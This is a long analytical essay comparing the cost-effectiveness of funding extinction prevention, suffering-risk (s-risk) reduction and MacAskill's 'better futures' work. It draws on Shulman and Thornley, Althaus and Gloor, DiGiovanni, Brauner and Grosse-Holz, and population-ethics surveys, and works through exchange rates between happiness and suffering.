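The $400,000 could instead go toward preventing a pandemic that kills everyone. Malaria nets and cage-free campaigns help a roughly countable number of individuals, so a large enough s-risk outweighs them even if the grant hardly changes the s-risk's probability. That reasoning doesn't work against extinction prevention, because the future lost to extinction may be as vast as any s-risk.

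Roughly speaking, a vaccine that stops a deadly virus makes a long future more likely without changing what that future is like. Its value comes from the lives it saves now and from whatever the future is worth once we count the suffering in it. People disagree mostly about how much the future is worth.

### The case from people alive today

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley try to justify preventing catastrophes without counting the benefits to future generations. They apply the cost-benefit test that American agencies already use for road safety and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they put the chance of one from nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or AI at 17 percent or more over the next century, or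 about 1.85 percent per decade. An American alive today would then have about a 1 percent chance of dying in such an event within ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

Their proposed program includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, safer laboratories and a network that checks wastewater for new pathogens, along with measures against nuclear war and AI disasters. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the probability of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They calculate the benefit to Americans as follows:

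1. A catastrophe would kill at least five of every nine people, so the program lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
2. The lowest value that the Department of Transportation puts on a life is $7 million, which makes the benefit $1.27 trillion.
3. Discounting by 7 percent a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion.

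About 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. Their share alone is worth about $517 billion, more than the program costs. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost. If each life is also valued at $11.8 million and the discount rate is 3 percent, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

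The weak point is the assumed 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours and judge that the program would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every 1,000. They call this a low bar, and it may be, but they don't derive the figure from data, and s-risk researchers couldn't derive theirs that way either.

A program can also pass a government's test and still be a poor choice for a donor. If we count people in every country, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves at least five million lives in expectation, at up to $80,000 each. If the cut is 0.5 points, the cost per life falls to $16,000. GiveWell's charities save a life for about $5,000. At the program's average rates, $400,000 would save 5 to 25 lives, compared with 80 from the health grant.

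The best parts of the program probably do much better than its average, and a donor who persuades a government to pay for them could direct far more than $400,000 to them. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* argues that even fairly small reductions in the risk could be highly cost-effective for someone who counts only people now alive, because extinction would end billions of lives early. To match the health grant, $400,000 would have to lower the probability of losing all eight billion people by 1 in 100 million.

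Extra spending also achieves less as protection improves. Shulman and Thornley imagine a 10 percent chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10 percent chance that it then destroys humanity's future, for a total risk of 1 percent. In their example, safer research would halve the chance of an outbreak, and wastewater monitoring would halve the chance that an outbreak destroys that future. Whichever is done first removes half a percentage point of risk, and the other then removes only a quarter of a point.

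A few projects do almost nothing for people alive today. Shulman and Thornley's main example is a refuge, a large shelter where a small group could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild civilization. They would let governments fund refuges to the extent that citizens are willing to pay for them. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year. The case for a refuge depends almost entirely on whether the rebuilt civilization would be good. Althaus and Gloor, writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk, suspect that it might be worse than the one it replaced, with harsher values and more dangerous arms races.

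### Lottery tickets over possible futures

Althaus and Gloor compare preventing extinction to buying lottery tickets, where each ticket is a possible future. A few are utopias by almost any moral standard. Others contain a great deal of happiness and some serious suffering, and the worst contain suffering on a scale never seen before. A donor who stops a deadly pandemic gets a random ticket, while one who prevents an s-risk removes some of the worst tickets from the draw.

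Whether a ticket is worth having depends on the exchange rate w. Preventing extinction is good for the future only if

expected happiness ÷ expected suffering > w

*Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization* also uses the exchange rate, which is a moral judgment, and the ratio, which is a forecast. Two people with identical values can therefore disagree about extinction because one is more optimistic.

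Althaus and Gloor report that prominent effective altruists privately estimated the ratio of future happiness to suffering at 1,000,000 to 1. At that ratio, even someone with a w of 100,000 should want humanity to survive.

Althaus and Gloor think the estimate is far too high. People tend to overrate the chance of events they hope for, and they avoid thinking about horrors. Technology has so far made things worse for farmed animals, even though few people wish animals harm. Above all, such an extreme ratio leaves hardly any room for error. Suppose a forecast implies a ratio of happiness to suffering of 1,000,000 to 1, but there is a 1 percent chance that the forecast is wrong and the two will be equal. If the total amount of experience is the same either way, the expected ratio falls to about 200 to 1.

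They still expect more happiness than suffering, perhaps much more, if extreme happiness counts as much as extreme suffering. But they add that most of the expected happiness comes from a few unlikely but enormously good futures, so the typical future is less likely to be good than the average suggests.

### The point where survival loses its value

Let the best feasible future have a value of 1 and extinction a value of 0. Suppose that, if humanity survives, the good outcomes together contribute 0.06 in expectation, and that there is a 1 percent chance of a future as bad as the best one is good. These numbers are invented. Leaving aside the people alive today, survival is worth

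0.06 − 0.01w

| Exchange rate w | Value of survival |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.05 |
| 3 | +0.03 |
| 6 | 0 |
| 10 | −0.04 |
| 100 | −0.94 |

The sign changes at w = 6, but that point depends on the forecast. It is w = 2 if the terrible future has a 3 percent chance and w = 60 if it has a 0.1 percent chance.

Someone who estimates that preventing extinction has negative expected value still has strong reasons not to make extinction more likely. DiGiovanni, who doubts that preventing extinction is good in expectation, rejects any attempt to cause it. He argues that an attempt would discredit the cause of reducing suffering, betray people with other values and risk lesser catastrophes that leave a worse world behind. Common sense and doubt about one's own moral theory also count heavily against it. He thinks people who reach a negative estimate should put their money into something else.

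A positive value for survival isn't enough to make extinction prevention the best use of money either. The Sentience Institute points out that prioritizing it assumes that survival and space settlement have a highly positive expected value. In the illustration, the value of survival is still positive at w = 5, but only a fifth of what it is at w = 1.

The same figures can be used to compare extinction prevention with s-risk work. Replacing the terrible future with an empty one gains w units, so lowering the probability of the terrible future by one in a million is worth w millionths of a unit. Lowering the probability of extinction by the same amount is worth only 0.06 − 0.01w millionths. An equal reduction in probability is therefore worth 20 times as much for the terrible future as for extinction at w = 1, and 100 times as much at w = 3. Extinction prevention does as much good per dollar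 only if a dollar lowers the probability of extinction by that many times as much as it would lower the probability of the terrible future.

Preventing human extinction may well do more good than reducing s-risks. At Shulman and Thornley's cautious rate, a $400,000 grant lowers the probability of a global catastrophe by 1 in a billion. If one in five of the catastrophes prevented would have killed everyone, the grant lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 5 billion. At w = 1, that is worth a hundred-billionth of the best feasible future. An s-risk grant with the four invented steps used earlier is worth the same if three of the steps take their high values. It does ten times as much good as the extinction grant if all four are high, and a thousandth as much if all four are low. At w = 3, the s-risk grant with three high values does five times as much good as the extinction grant.

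This comparison overstates the value of the s-risk grant because it assumes a future as bad as the best future would be good, and most s-risks would be much milder. If the s-risk involved a hundredth as much suffering, the grant would do a hundredth as much good.

Neglect could be an argument for either cause. One contributor to the *Discussion Thread* of an online debate among effective altruists argues that most people already want humanity to continue, so altruists should concentrate on the suffering that others overlook. But people can want humanity to survive without paying for it. Each person who works for a safer world bears most of the burden of that work and receives a tiny share of the benefit, and Shulman and Thornley put worldwide spending on preventing AI catastrophes below $100 million a year. That is still about 50 times what CLR and CRS spend together.

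### Moral views behind the exchange rate

Classical utilitarianism sets w at 1, so happiness and equally intense suffering cancel out. It therefore implies that a universe without any minds is a tragedy, even though nobody is there to miss anything. An essay in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023) says that its author once accepted this implication despite finding it counterintuitive, but no longer does.

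Classical utilitarianism has a worse consequence, which philosophers call the Very Repugnant Conclusion. The theory implies that a world with a vast population in torment is better than one where everyone flourishes and nobody suffers, as long as the first world also contains enough people whose lives are barely worth living. DiGiovanni considers it highly plausible that a world containing any amount of torment is never better than a perfect world, however many slightly pleasant lives it also contains. Defenders of symmetry reply that nobody can picture such numbers, so we intuitively underestimate how much the slight pleasures add up to.

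A moderately suffering-focused view sets w higher, perhaps at 3 or 10. This barely helps with the Very Repugnant Conclusion, since a w of 10 only means that ten times as many slightly pleasant lives are needed to outweigh the same suffering. The view also has to define a unit of happiness equal to a unit of suffering before applying the weight. Ord objects, in an essay against negative utilitarianism (the family of views that give suffering extra weight), that the natural unit comes from the trades people would make in their own lives. Suppose a woman would gladly accept an hour of pain for three hours of joy. Refusing the trade on her behalf because of a moral view makes her worse off by her own standards, and doing the same for everybody makes everybody worse off.

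A defender can reply that the woman receives the joy herself and agrees to suffer for it, whereas someone whose torment accompanies another person's bliss gets nothing in return. So w could be 1 within a life and higher between lives, but anyone who holds this view must explain why the boundary between two people matters so much.

Other views allow no finite w. Ord distinguishes an absolute version, on which only suffering counts, from a lexical one, on which happiness counts but can never outweigh any suffering. Both versions rank an empty world above a flourishing one in which somebody once pricks a finger, which few people can believe. A threshold version says that happiness can outweigh pinpricks but not torture. Its difficulty is that one degree of pain then separates suffering that happiness can outweigh from suffering that no amount of happiness can.

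Critics argue this point in small steps. Most people would agree that a slightly milder pain is worse if it has many more victims. Enough of these steps lead from torture to pinpricks, so some number of pinpricks must be worse than torture. If happiness can outweigh those pinpricks, it can also outweigh the torture. DiGiovanni answers that the argument has the same structure as the devil's offers to the dying person in the last section. Someone who refuses one of those offers, or denies that "better than" carries over from step to step, can respond the same way here.

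Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, also offers a positive argument for a threshold. It relies on two main premises, together with some principles about how to rank populations:

1. Some number of terrible lives is worse than any number of lives that are only slightly bad.
2. Adding any group of happy people makes the world worse if enough people with bad lives come with them.

The second premise implies that any happy population, however large, becomes a net loss if enough slightly bad lives accompany it. The first implies that replacing those slightly bad lives with the terrible ones makes the outcome even worse. So no happy population can compensate for the terrible lives. A classical utilitarian will reject the first premise, because enough slightly bad lives add up to more suffering than any fixed number of terrible ones.

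Some philosophers distinguish between people who already exist and people who might. Jan Narveson wrote in 1973, "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Most who agree still believe it is bad to create miserable people, a combination known as the asymmetry. On this view, future happy lives add nothing to the case for survival, and future miserable lives count against it. In the illustration, this makes survival worth −0.01w. Someone who accepts the asymmetry can still want to stop a pandemic for the sake of the people it would kill.

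The asymmetry is hard to justify, because if a child's future misery is a reason not to have the child, one would expect its future happiness to be a reason in favor. One answer is that a person with a terrible life can be worse off for having been created, but nobody can be better off, since the alternative is no life at all. Anyone who gives this answer has to explain why a terrible life can be compared with never existing but a good life can't. Neutrality also runs into trouble when there are three options. If creating a child with a good life is exactly as good as creating nobody, and so is creating the same child with an excellent life, then the two lives should be equally good, and they plainly aren't.

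In *Why prevent human extinction?*, Fanciullo describes recent theories on which humanity's existence has a value of its own, beyond how well people's lives go. If this added 0.02 to the value of survival in the illustration, that value would change sign at w = 8 instead of 6. The addition would make no difference to people who hold that nothing can outweigh torture.

### How people trade happiness against suffering

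Psychologists have tried to find out where most people stand. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants. In the first, 474 Americans recruited online were split into two groups. One group imagined a world of 1,000 people, some of whom always felt something like falling in love, while the rest always felt something like being tortured. These participants said what percentage would have to be happy for the world to be better than no world at all.

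Their average answer was about 76 percent. The other group imagined everyone in the world alternating between the two states, and said what share of the time people would have to be happy. Their average was 75 percent, almost the same, which gives little support to the idea that w is higher between lives than within one.

A ratio of three happy people to every unhappy one suggests a w of about 3, at which survival still has a positive value in the illustration. But torture may be more intense than falling in love, in which case even a participant who gave equal weight to equal amounts of happiness and suffering would ask for more happy people. Caviola and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with a scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the greatest bliss. They assigned each of 356 people to one of four combinations.

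| Happy people | Unhappy people | Average share required to be happy | Share required if w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme (+100) | Extreme (−100) | 72% | 50% |
| Mild (+1) | Mild (−1) | 65% | 50% |
| Mild (+1) | Extreme (−100) | 82% | 99% |
| Extreme (+100) | Mild (−1) | 62% | 1% |

The last column comes from adding up the points on the scale, not from the experiment, and comparing it with the participants' answers shows that they weren't adding up points. They asked for fewer happy people than a classical utilitarian would when happiness was mild and suffering extreme, as if suffering counted for less than happiness, but for about 60 times as many when happiness was extreme and suffering mild. They took intensity into account only weakly, so their answers don't give a precise exchange rate between happiness and suffering.

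Averages also hide disagreement. A person who answers 50 percent has a w of 1, and a person who answers 99 percent has a w of 99. Their average answer is 74.5 percent, which gives a w of about 3, far from either person's own.

People demand much higher exchange rates when they have to cause the suffering themselves. Caviola and colleagues describe an older pilot study in which 14 people imagined a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and another person ten minutes of equally intense pleasure. All refused to press it. When they were asked how much pleasure would change their minds, nobody named less than 800 minutes. When the pleasure went to many people for a minute each, 13 of the 14 said no number of people would be enough. The sample is tiny, and people may refuse to harm a stranger without thinking the resulting world would be worse.

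Few people seem to accept the strict form of the asymmetry. In experiments by Caviola and colleagues, participants thought it was good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones. In an earlier study by the economist Dean Spears, about 75 percent of participants said that a possible child's happiness and suffering would both be morally relevant to a couple's decision whether to have the child, and only 15 percent said that suffering alone would be.

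The number of lives may matter more to people when those lives are bad. In another of Spears's studies, 69 percent of participants preferred a smaller population of bad lives to a larger one, but only 46 percent preferred a larger population of excellent lives to a smaller one. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* argues from such findings that ordinary moral views support preventing futures with many miserable beings. However, some of Spears's participants mentioned overpopulation, and concern about it may have made participants less keen on larger populations of any kind.

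Judgments about extinction depend on forecasts as much as on values. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which 23 percent of people judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a disaster that kills almost everyone. The share rose to 50 percent when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 percent when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than today's.

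### Whether survivors would do good

In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz (2018) make a detailed case for expecting a good future. They begin by imagining that life as it is today spreads through space, and find that whether this future is good depends on how much small animals count. In their model, it is good if each animal's weight is proportional to its number of neurons, but bad if the weight is proportional to the square root of that number. An insect with a millionth as many neurons as a human would count for a millionth of a human under the first rule and a thousandth under the second, and insects vastly outnumber people.

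Brauner and Grosse-Holz rely more on what future people, or other powerful agents, will want. Those agents might want what we would want after careful reflection, things to which we are indifferent, or what we would most like to avoid. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the last is unlikely, because very few possible goals are the precise opposite of ours and most people would rather see others happy than miserable. Agents with powerful technology would then deliberately create much more happiness than suffering.

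They concede that harmful side effects could spoil this, for instance if indifferent agents treated digital minds as badly as factory farms treat animals. But they think even a little concern for such minds would make a large difference, because resources used deliberately to create happiness produce far more of it, per unit, than the suffering that other uses cause by accident.

DiGiovanni disputes this for several reasons. Many people think a good future needs several things at once, such as knowledge, freedom, friendship and variety, while intense pain alone is enough to make a future bad. If five conditions each had an independent 50 percent chance, all five would hold only about 3 percent of the time. He also expects the agents who spread furthest to be those who most value spreading life, including lives full of suffering. Even small probabilities matter at this scale, since a one in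 a million chance that people would fill a million planets with wildlife would raise the expected number of wild animals by as many as live on Earth today. Pilz, Bergman and colleagues also explain in a critique how preventing extinction could do harm in expectation.

People who expect humanity to do harm should also ask what would happen without it. Another species might evolve on Earth and settle space, or visitors from elsewhere might take the room that humans left. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that the successors' values would probably be further from ours, so pessimists should object less to human survival. DiGiovanni turns this into a condition. If p is the probability that others settle the same region after our extinction, and their settlement would be x times as bad as ours, survival is the lesser evil only if

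x > 1 ÷ p

If the chance of successors is 20 percent, the successors would have to be more than five times as bad as humans. He adds that they would probably arrive millions of years later and so reach less of space, which makes the condition harder to meet.

If humanity survives, it might also relieve suffering that already exists on other planets. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate that this could outweigh the suffering humanity would create, assuming future agents spend 40 times as much on goals we would endorse as on opposite ones. DiGiovanni thinks the ratio should be 10 at most, which reverses the result, and nobody has evidence that would show which figure is closer to the truth.

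The two sides disagree less on practical matters. Most pandemics that could kill everyone are far more likely to kill only part of humanity, and the survivors might build a crueler or less cooperative civilization, so preventing pandemics also affects the quality of the future. Brauner and Grosse-Holz roughly estimate that avoiding these lesser catastrophes has about half the long-run benefit of avoiding extinction. Preventing pandemics also encourages countries to cooperate, which could lower some s-risks. DiGiovanni agrees that protecting cooperation is promising, but a donor who mainly wants cooperation could fund it directly.

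Brauner and Grosse-Holz also tested their conclusion on the least favorable moral outlook they could construct, one that is strongly focused on preventing bad things, unusual and unlikely to change. Even on that outlook, targeted work against extinction looked neutral or merely unexciting. They suggest that people with such values will probably prefer projects that improve the future without aiming mainly at survival. On that point, they and DiGiovanni give a strongly suffering-focused donor much the same advice. (Extinction caused by AI is a separate case, since the AI itself might settle space.)

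### Leaving the decision to later generations

Someone who can't tell whether the future will be good might still want humanity to survive, so that wiser people can decide later. If those people conclude that settling space would cause too much suffering, they can stay on Earth. Extinction would permanently remove that choice. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value".

Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept the argument but think the benefit is small. Later generations would need better values than ours or a better understanding of what settlement would bring, the will to act on their conclusion against strong economic incentives, and the power to stop every group that wanted to leave. People with these qualities would probably settle space fairly humanely anyway. The worst futures come from rulers or machines that are cruel or indifferent, and they wouldn't stop for moral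 reasons. *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, a section of a master's thesis in philosophy, defends the same conclusion.

Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that well-meaning people would settle space by mistake, causing a loss of 10 units, and a 5 percent chance that indifferent rulers would do so, causing a loss of 100. The expected loss is 0.5 + 5, or 5.5 units. If the well-meaning people discover their mistake in time, the option to stop reduces the expected loss by 0.5 units, or about 9 percent. In Brauner and Grosse-Holz's model, where the value of the future most likely lies between −0.9 and 0.9, option value adds 0.07.

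That is small compared with the range, but not compared with a value of survival near zero. Adding 0.07 to the value of survival in the earlier illustration would more than double it at w = 1, and it would turn negative at w = 13 instead of w = 6. The sum is only suggestive, because the two models use different units. The option is also worth different amounts to people with different values. People who already feel certain that no happiness can outweigh torture don't expect later generations to change their minds, though they might still learn from those generations how much torture a settled galaxy would contain.

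Humanity could also survive and still lose the option. Once settlers have left for many star systems, nobody may be able to call them back, and a permanent dictatorship could end the choice as surely as extinction would. A pandemic vaccine protects against neither, so a donor who values the option also has reason to fund institutions that would keep space settlement reversible.

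## Making a surviving future much better instead

A vaccine that prevents extinction does little to determine what the future will be like. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that improving the future we get if we survive deserves about as much effort as survival itself, because a future without any catastrophe could still fall far short of what was possible. MacAskill, who defended strong longtermism with Hilary Greaves, wrote the essay series for Forethought, a nonprofit that studies how to manage the arrival of superintelligent AI. Fin Moorhouse co-wrote two of the essays.

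S-risk work and better-futures work both aim to improve the futures in which humanity survives. S-risk work tries to make the worst of those futures less likely, while better-futures work mostly tries to make the best ones more likely. MacAskill doesn't see the two as opposed, and he accepts that s-risks might be the top priority for people with certain values. Someone with $400,000 to give still has to choose which to fund.

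### Survival times flourishing

MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell set out the case in Forethought's *Supplement*. They measure value as the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the universe. Extinction has a value of 0. The best feasible future, which they place at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, has a value of 1. They then simplify the expected value of the future in four steps:

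1. Separate what happens before 2100 from what happens afterward. Longtermists think the later part matters so much more that they can compare actions by that part alone.
2. Split the later part according to whether humanity survives this century: EV = P(survival) × EV(future with survival) + P(no survival) × EV(future without survival).
3. Count as "no survival" anything that all but guarantees a future within 0.001 of zero, such as extinction or a takeover by AI that fills space with worthless structures. The second product is then close to zero and drops out.
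4. Assume that nobody today can change humanity's chance of lasting through later centuries. That chance multiplies the value of every option equally, so it doesn't affect their ranking.

What remains is

EV ≈ S × F

where S is the chance of surviving this century and F is the expected value of the future if humanity survives.

MacAskill illustrates the model with an S of 0.8 and an F of 0.1. Removing all risk to survival would gain 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.02. Making every surviving future as good as possible would gain 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72, which is 36 times as much. Since no project will solve either problem completely, the supplement also compares the gains from solving 1 percent of each:

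| S | F | Close 1% of the shortfall in F | Remove 1% of the risk to survival | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.00325 | 0.00175 | 1.9 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.009025 | 0.000025 | 361 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.009801 | 0.000001 | 9,801 |

The gains in the last row differ from the published gains of 0.9801 and 0.0001, which are both 100 times too large. The published ratio is still correct because the two errors cancel.

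These ratios depend on treating 1 percent of each problem as equal progress. In the middle row, removing 1 percent of the risk to survival raises S from 0.95 to 0.9505. Closing 1 percent of the shortfall raises F from 0.05 to 0.0595, which makes the expected future 19 percent better. These two changes are unlikely to cost the same. If we instead raise S and F by one percentage point each, the ratios shrink to 1.3, 19 and 99.

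Forethought estimates that the problem of flourishing is around 100 times larger in scale than the problem of survival. It guesses that work on flourishing is also 10 to 100 times more neglected but 10 to 100 times less tractable, so these two factors roughly cancel. Taken literally, these figures give work on flourishing an advantage of 10 to 1,000 times over work on survival. But Forethought claims only that the two causes are at least "in the same ballpark", and MacAskill calls tractability the strongest argument against his view.

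The argument that improving a surviving future is neglected is easier to follow. Most people don't want to die, so governments will probably spend more on survival as the dangers become clearer. But hardly anyone has a personal stake in who controls distant galaxies or how well they're used.

Forethought also argues that survival is worth less than the average future's value suggests, because catastrophes are more likely in worlds that are worse than average. In its example, the world is equally likely to be well run, with an F of 0.19 and a 2 percent risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with an F of 0.01 and a 38 percent risk. Someone who prevents a catastrophe has a 95 percent chance of being in the badly run world. The future they save is therefore worth 0.019 on average, compared with 0.10 across both worlds. It might even have negative value, since threats and vast suffering may also be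 most likely in dangerous worlds. The same discount doesn't apply to s-risk work, because preventing torture is worth as much in a badly run world as in a well-run one.

### What one average hides

Forethought assumes that F is positive and counts s-risks among the things that lower it. But very different prospects can have the same average. If every surviving future were worth 0.05, none would be worse than extinction. F is also 0.05 if survival brings a 6 percent chance of the best feasible future, a 1 percent chance of a future as bad as the best one is good, and a 93 percent chance of a future worth 0.

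That second prospect matches the illustration in the last section, where survival is worth 0.06 − 0.01w. F is therefore 0.05 only if happiness and suffering count equally (w = 1). If w is greater than 6, raising S makes the expected long-run future worse.

In April 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, devoted a week to the series, and MacAskill (2026) reposted the supplement there. One reader complained in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that the series takes a good future for granted. The reader argued that future people may change themselves and their descendants so much that we should expect their world to be neutral by our standards. Moorhouse conceded that the series doesn't discuss negative futures. He said that leaving them out allowed a more focused argument, and that he and MacAskill don't think such futures are very unlikely or unworthy of attention.

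Including them makes a direct comparison possible. Suppose S is 0.95 and survival brings the odds just described. One project removes 1 percent of the risk to survival, another closes 1 percent of the shortfall in F by making the best future more likely, and a third removes 1 percent of the s-risk by replacing the terrible future with an empty one. To keep the second project's gain the same at every exchange rate, we can fix the shortfall at its size when w is 1. The gains are then:

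| Exchange rate w | Survival project | Better-futures project | S-risk project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000025 | 0.009 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | −0.00002 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| 95 | −0.0004 | 0.009 | 0.009 |

The better-futures project gains 0.01 × 0.95 × 0.95, and the s-risk project gains 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.95 × w. These gains are equal when w = 95, or when w = 9.5 if the same money removes 10 percent of the s-risk instead of 1 percent. If the s-risk involved a tenth as much suffering, both values of w would be ten times as high.

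In draft work, MacAskill tentatively estimates that bads such as suffering deserve 4 to 10 times as much weight as goods. At those weights, the s-risk project would have to remove about 10 to 24 percent of the s-risk for every 1 percent of the shortfall that the better-futures project closes. He suspects that work to capture the upside is generally the higher priority, "although I'm far from certain". He expects people to miss opportunities to create good things more often than they create bad ones. He also thinks s-risks are hard to reduce, and notes that many people in that field have concluded they are clueless about how to do it. But cluelessness about the far future is just as much a problem for efforts to bring about the best outcomes.

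The comparison changes a lot if we count how much probability each project moves. To close 1 percent of the shortfall, the better-futures project must shift 0.95 percentage points from worthless futures to the best one, while the s-risk project shifts 0.01 percentage points from the terrible future to the empty one. The break-even rate of 95 comes entirely from that difference. If both projects shifted the same amount of probability, the s-risk project would do more good at any exchange rate above 1.

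Neither assumption is obviously right. Lowering a 1 percent s-risk by 0.95 percentage points would mean removing almost all of it, so equal shifts are unrealistic for large projects. They are possible for small grants, which might move either probability by one in a billion. A donor then needs to know which shift is cheaper.

### Bull's-eyes and classes of disaster

The Center on Long-Term Risk grants that people who care about both happiness and suffering could probably create more happiness than they could prevent suffering. But it argues that creating vast happiness without vast suffering requires great control over the future, because the target is narrow, and that reducing s-risks by steering away from whole classes of terrible outcomes "could arguably be easier".

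MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in detail for half of this claim, that the bull's-eye is small. They describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and happy people, with no war and very little suffering. If value grows in proportion to the resources a civilization uses well, even a flourishing civilization that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion of the value it could, because it would leave the other reachable galaxies empty. Using more galaxies wouldn't be enough if people filled them with, for example, billions of digital workers who are content but could have had far better lives.

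They also suggest that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, such as freedom, happiness and diversity. Suppose there are five, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but their product averages only about 0.03. A future that beats three-quarters of the others scores 0.034, and only one in a thousand scores above about 0.48. When F was 0.05, closing 1 percent of the shortfall required making the expected future 19 percent better. In a model like this, that means raising one factor's average from 0.5 to about 0.6 for the whole of the long-run future.

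So the narrowness of the target makes the possible gain large but also hard to achieve. Forethought can reply that nobody has to reach the best possible future, since raising F from 0.10 to 0.20 is worth as much as raising it from 0.45 to 0.55. But if most futures are worth almost nothing compared with the best few, F depends mostly on the chance of reaching one of those few, and raising F mainly means raising that chance.

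MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the best futures are a narrow target even on most views that put a limit on value, though such views might seem to make a happy solar system already close to the best possible world. Suppose the good and the bad in a future each count for at most 1, and that one star system's worth of either counts for 0.5. A civilization spread over 10^22 stars would come very close to the limit on good. But if it used one part in 10^22 of its resources, or one star system's worth, to create suffering, about half of the future's value would be lost. More happiness could hardly make up for this, so the only way to improve such a future much would be to remove the suffering. On this view, a donor who wants the best future and one who wants less suffering should do much the same work. But removing the last trace of suffering is as narrow a target as any utopia, and much narrower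 than preventing an s-risk.

How value grows also affects how much risk is worth taking to reach the best outcomes. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare two strategies. The cautious one has a 90 percent chance of a common-sense utopia, a 5 percent chance of a near-best future and a 5 percent chance of extinction. The ambitious one has a 70 percent chance of a near-best future, a 20 percent chance of extinction and a 10 percent chance of a dystopia. If we use their illustrative values and treat the near-best future as the best feasible one and the dystopia as the worst, the strategies score as follows:

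| Moral view | Cautious strategy | Ambitious strategy |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on good or bad | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Limits on both | 0.77 | 0.6 |
| Limit on good only | 0.77 | −999 |

The last score is so low because the badness of suffering has no limit on that view, and the example puts the worst future at −10,000. The best feasible future has the same value on all three views, so the disagreement comes from the values given to the common-sense utopia and the dystopia.

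### Whether people will aim at the good anyway

A small target can be easy to hit if people aim at it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an airplane, but airplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore ask whether future people would work out what is good and then pursue it.

They doubt that most people would. People with very different values agree about health and wealth today, partly because both are useful for almost any goal. Once everyone has plenty of both, those who care only about pleasure might fill space with minds in constant bliss, which people who value knowledge and friendship would consider a terrible waste. AI advisers could correct factual mistakes, but people may choose advisers that share their assumptions, or ignore advice they dislike. Greater wealth may not make people much more generous either. MacAskill and Moorhouse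 estimate that each year billionaires give away only about 6 percent of what their fortunes could earn.

They are more hopeful about trade between people with different values. If most people would be satisfied with a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way, a minority who want as many happy beings as possible could have the other galaxies, and both groups would get nearly everything they want. MacAskill once put F below 0.01. He raised his estimate close to 0.1 because of arguments like these, then lowered it slightly after further analysis, to between 0.05 and 0.1.

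Trade could also prevent some s-risks, perhaps more easily than it could produce a near-best future. People who disagree about the best use of a galaxy can still agree that nobody should be tortured in it. If better treatment of digital minds costs little, a minority who care about them could pay everyone else to provide it. That weakens the case for spending money now on s-risks that would arise as by-products, since people in the future may be able to fix them cheaply.

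MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that threats could undermine the benefits of trade, which they consider the most likely route to a great future. They imagine Alice, who doesn't care about animals, threatening to mistreat them unless Bob, who does, gives her some of his resources. Whether or not Bob gives in, he may think the world is worse than if Alice had never been there. CLR's research on bargaining is about the same problem, so it could help to secure the best futures as well as prevent the worst.

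The other half of CLR's claim, that terrible outcomes are easier to avoid, has less support. Donors can probably identify such outcomes more easily, since someone who can't decide between pleasure, knowledge and friendship as the highest good can still rule out mass torture. But knowing what to avoid doesn't make it easy to lower its probability. If the s-risk has only a 1 percent chance of happening without the donor's help, the remaining danger may come from the people or machines that are hardest to influence.

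CLR also suggests that many more arrangements of matter would involve strong suffering than would be highly valuable, so a process aimed at neither is more likely to produce suffering by accident. This makes s-risks more probable, but it also gives people more disasters to prevent. These may vary widely, and a safeguard against one kind may do nothing about the others.

Another reader in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* agreed that the best futures are a narrow target, but argued that because we'll probably miss it, we should improve society step by step and settle for a future that is very good and stable. MacAskill's own aim is closer to this than the target metaphor implies. He wants society to reach "viatopia", his term for a state with little existential risk in which many moral views can flourish, many futures remain open and people make major decisions thoughtfully. A donor could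 support that without knowing what the best future looks like. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* finds the central argument "surprisingly robust" but says the essays often speculate too much about how the future will go.

### What each field would do with the money

In its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), Forethought asked for $3.9 million to expand and operate until June 2027, or $2.4 million to continue at its existing size. It already had enough money to stay that size until mid-December 2026. Its basic budget for 2026 was $4.1 million for about 13 full-time positions, or roughly $320,000 each including overhead. At that rate, $400,000 would pay for one researcher for about 15 months. The same amount would cover a year of staff costs for several people at CLR, excluding CLR's overhead.

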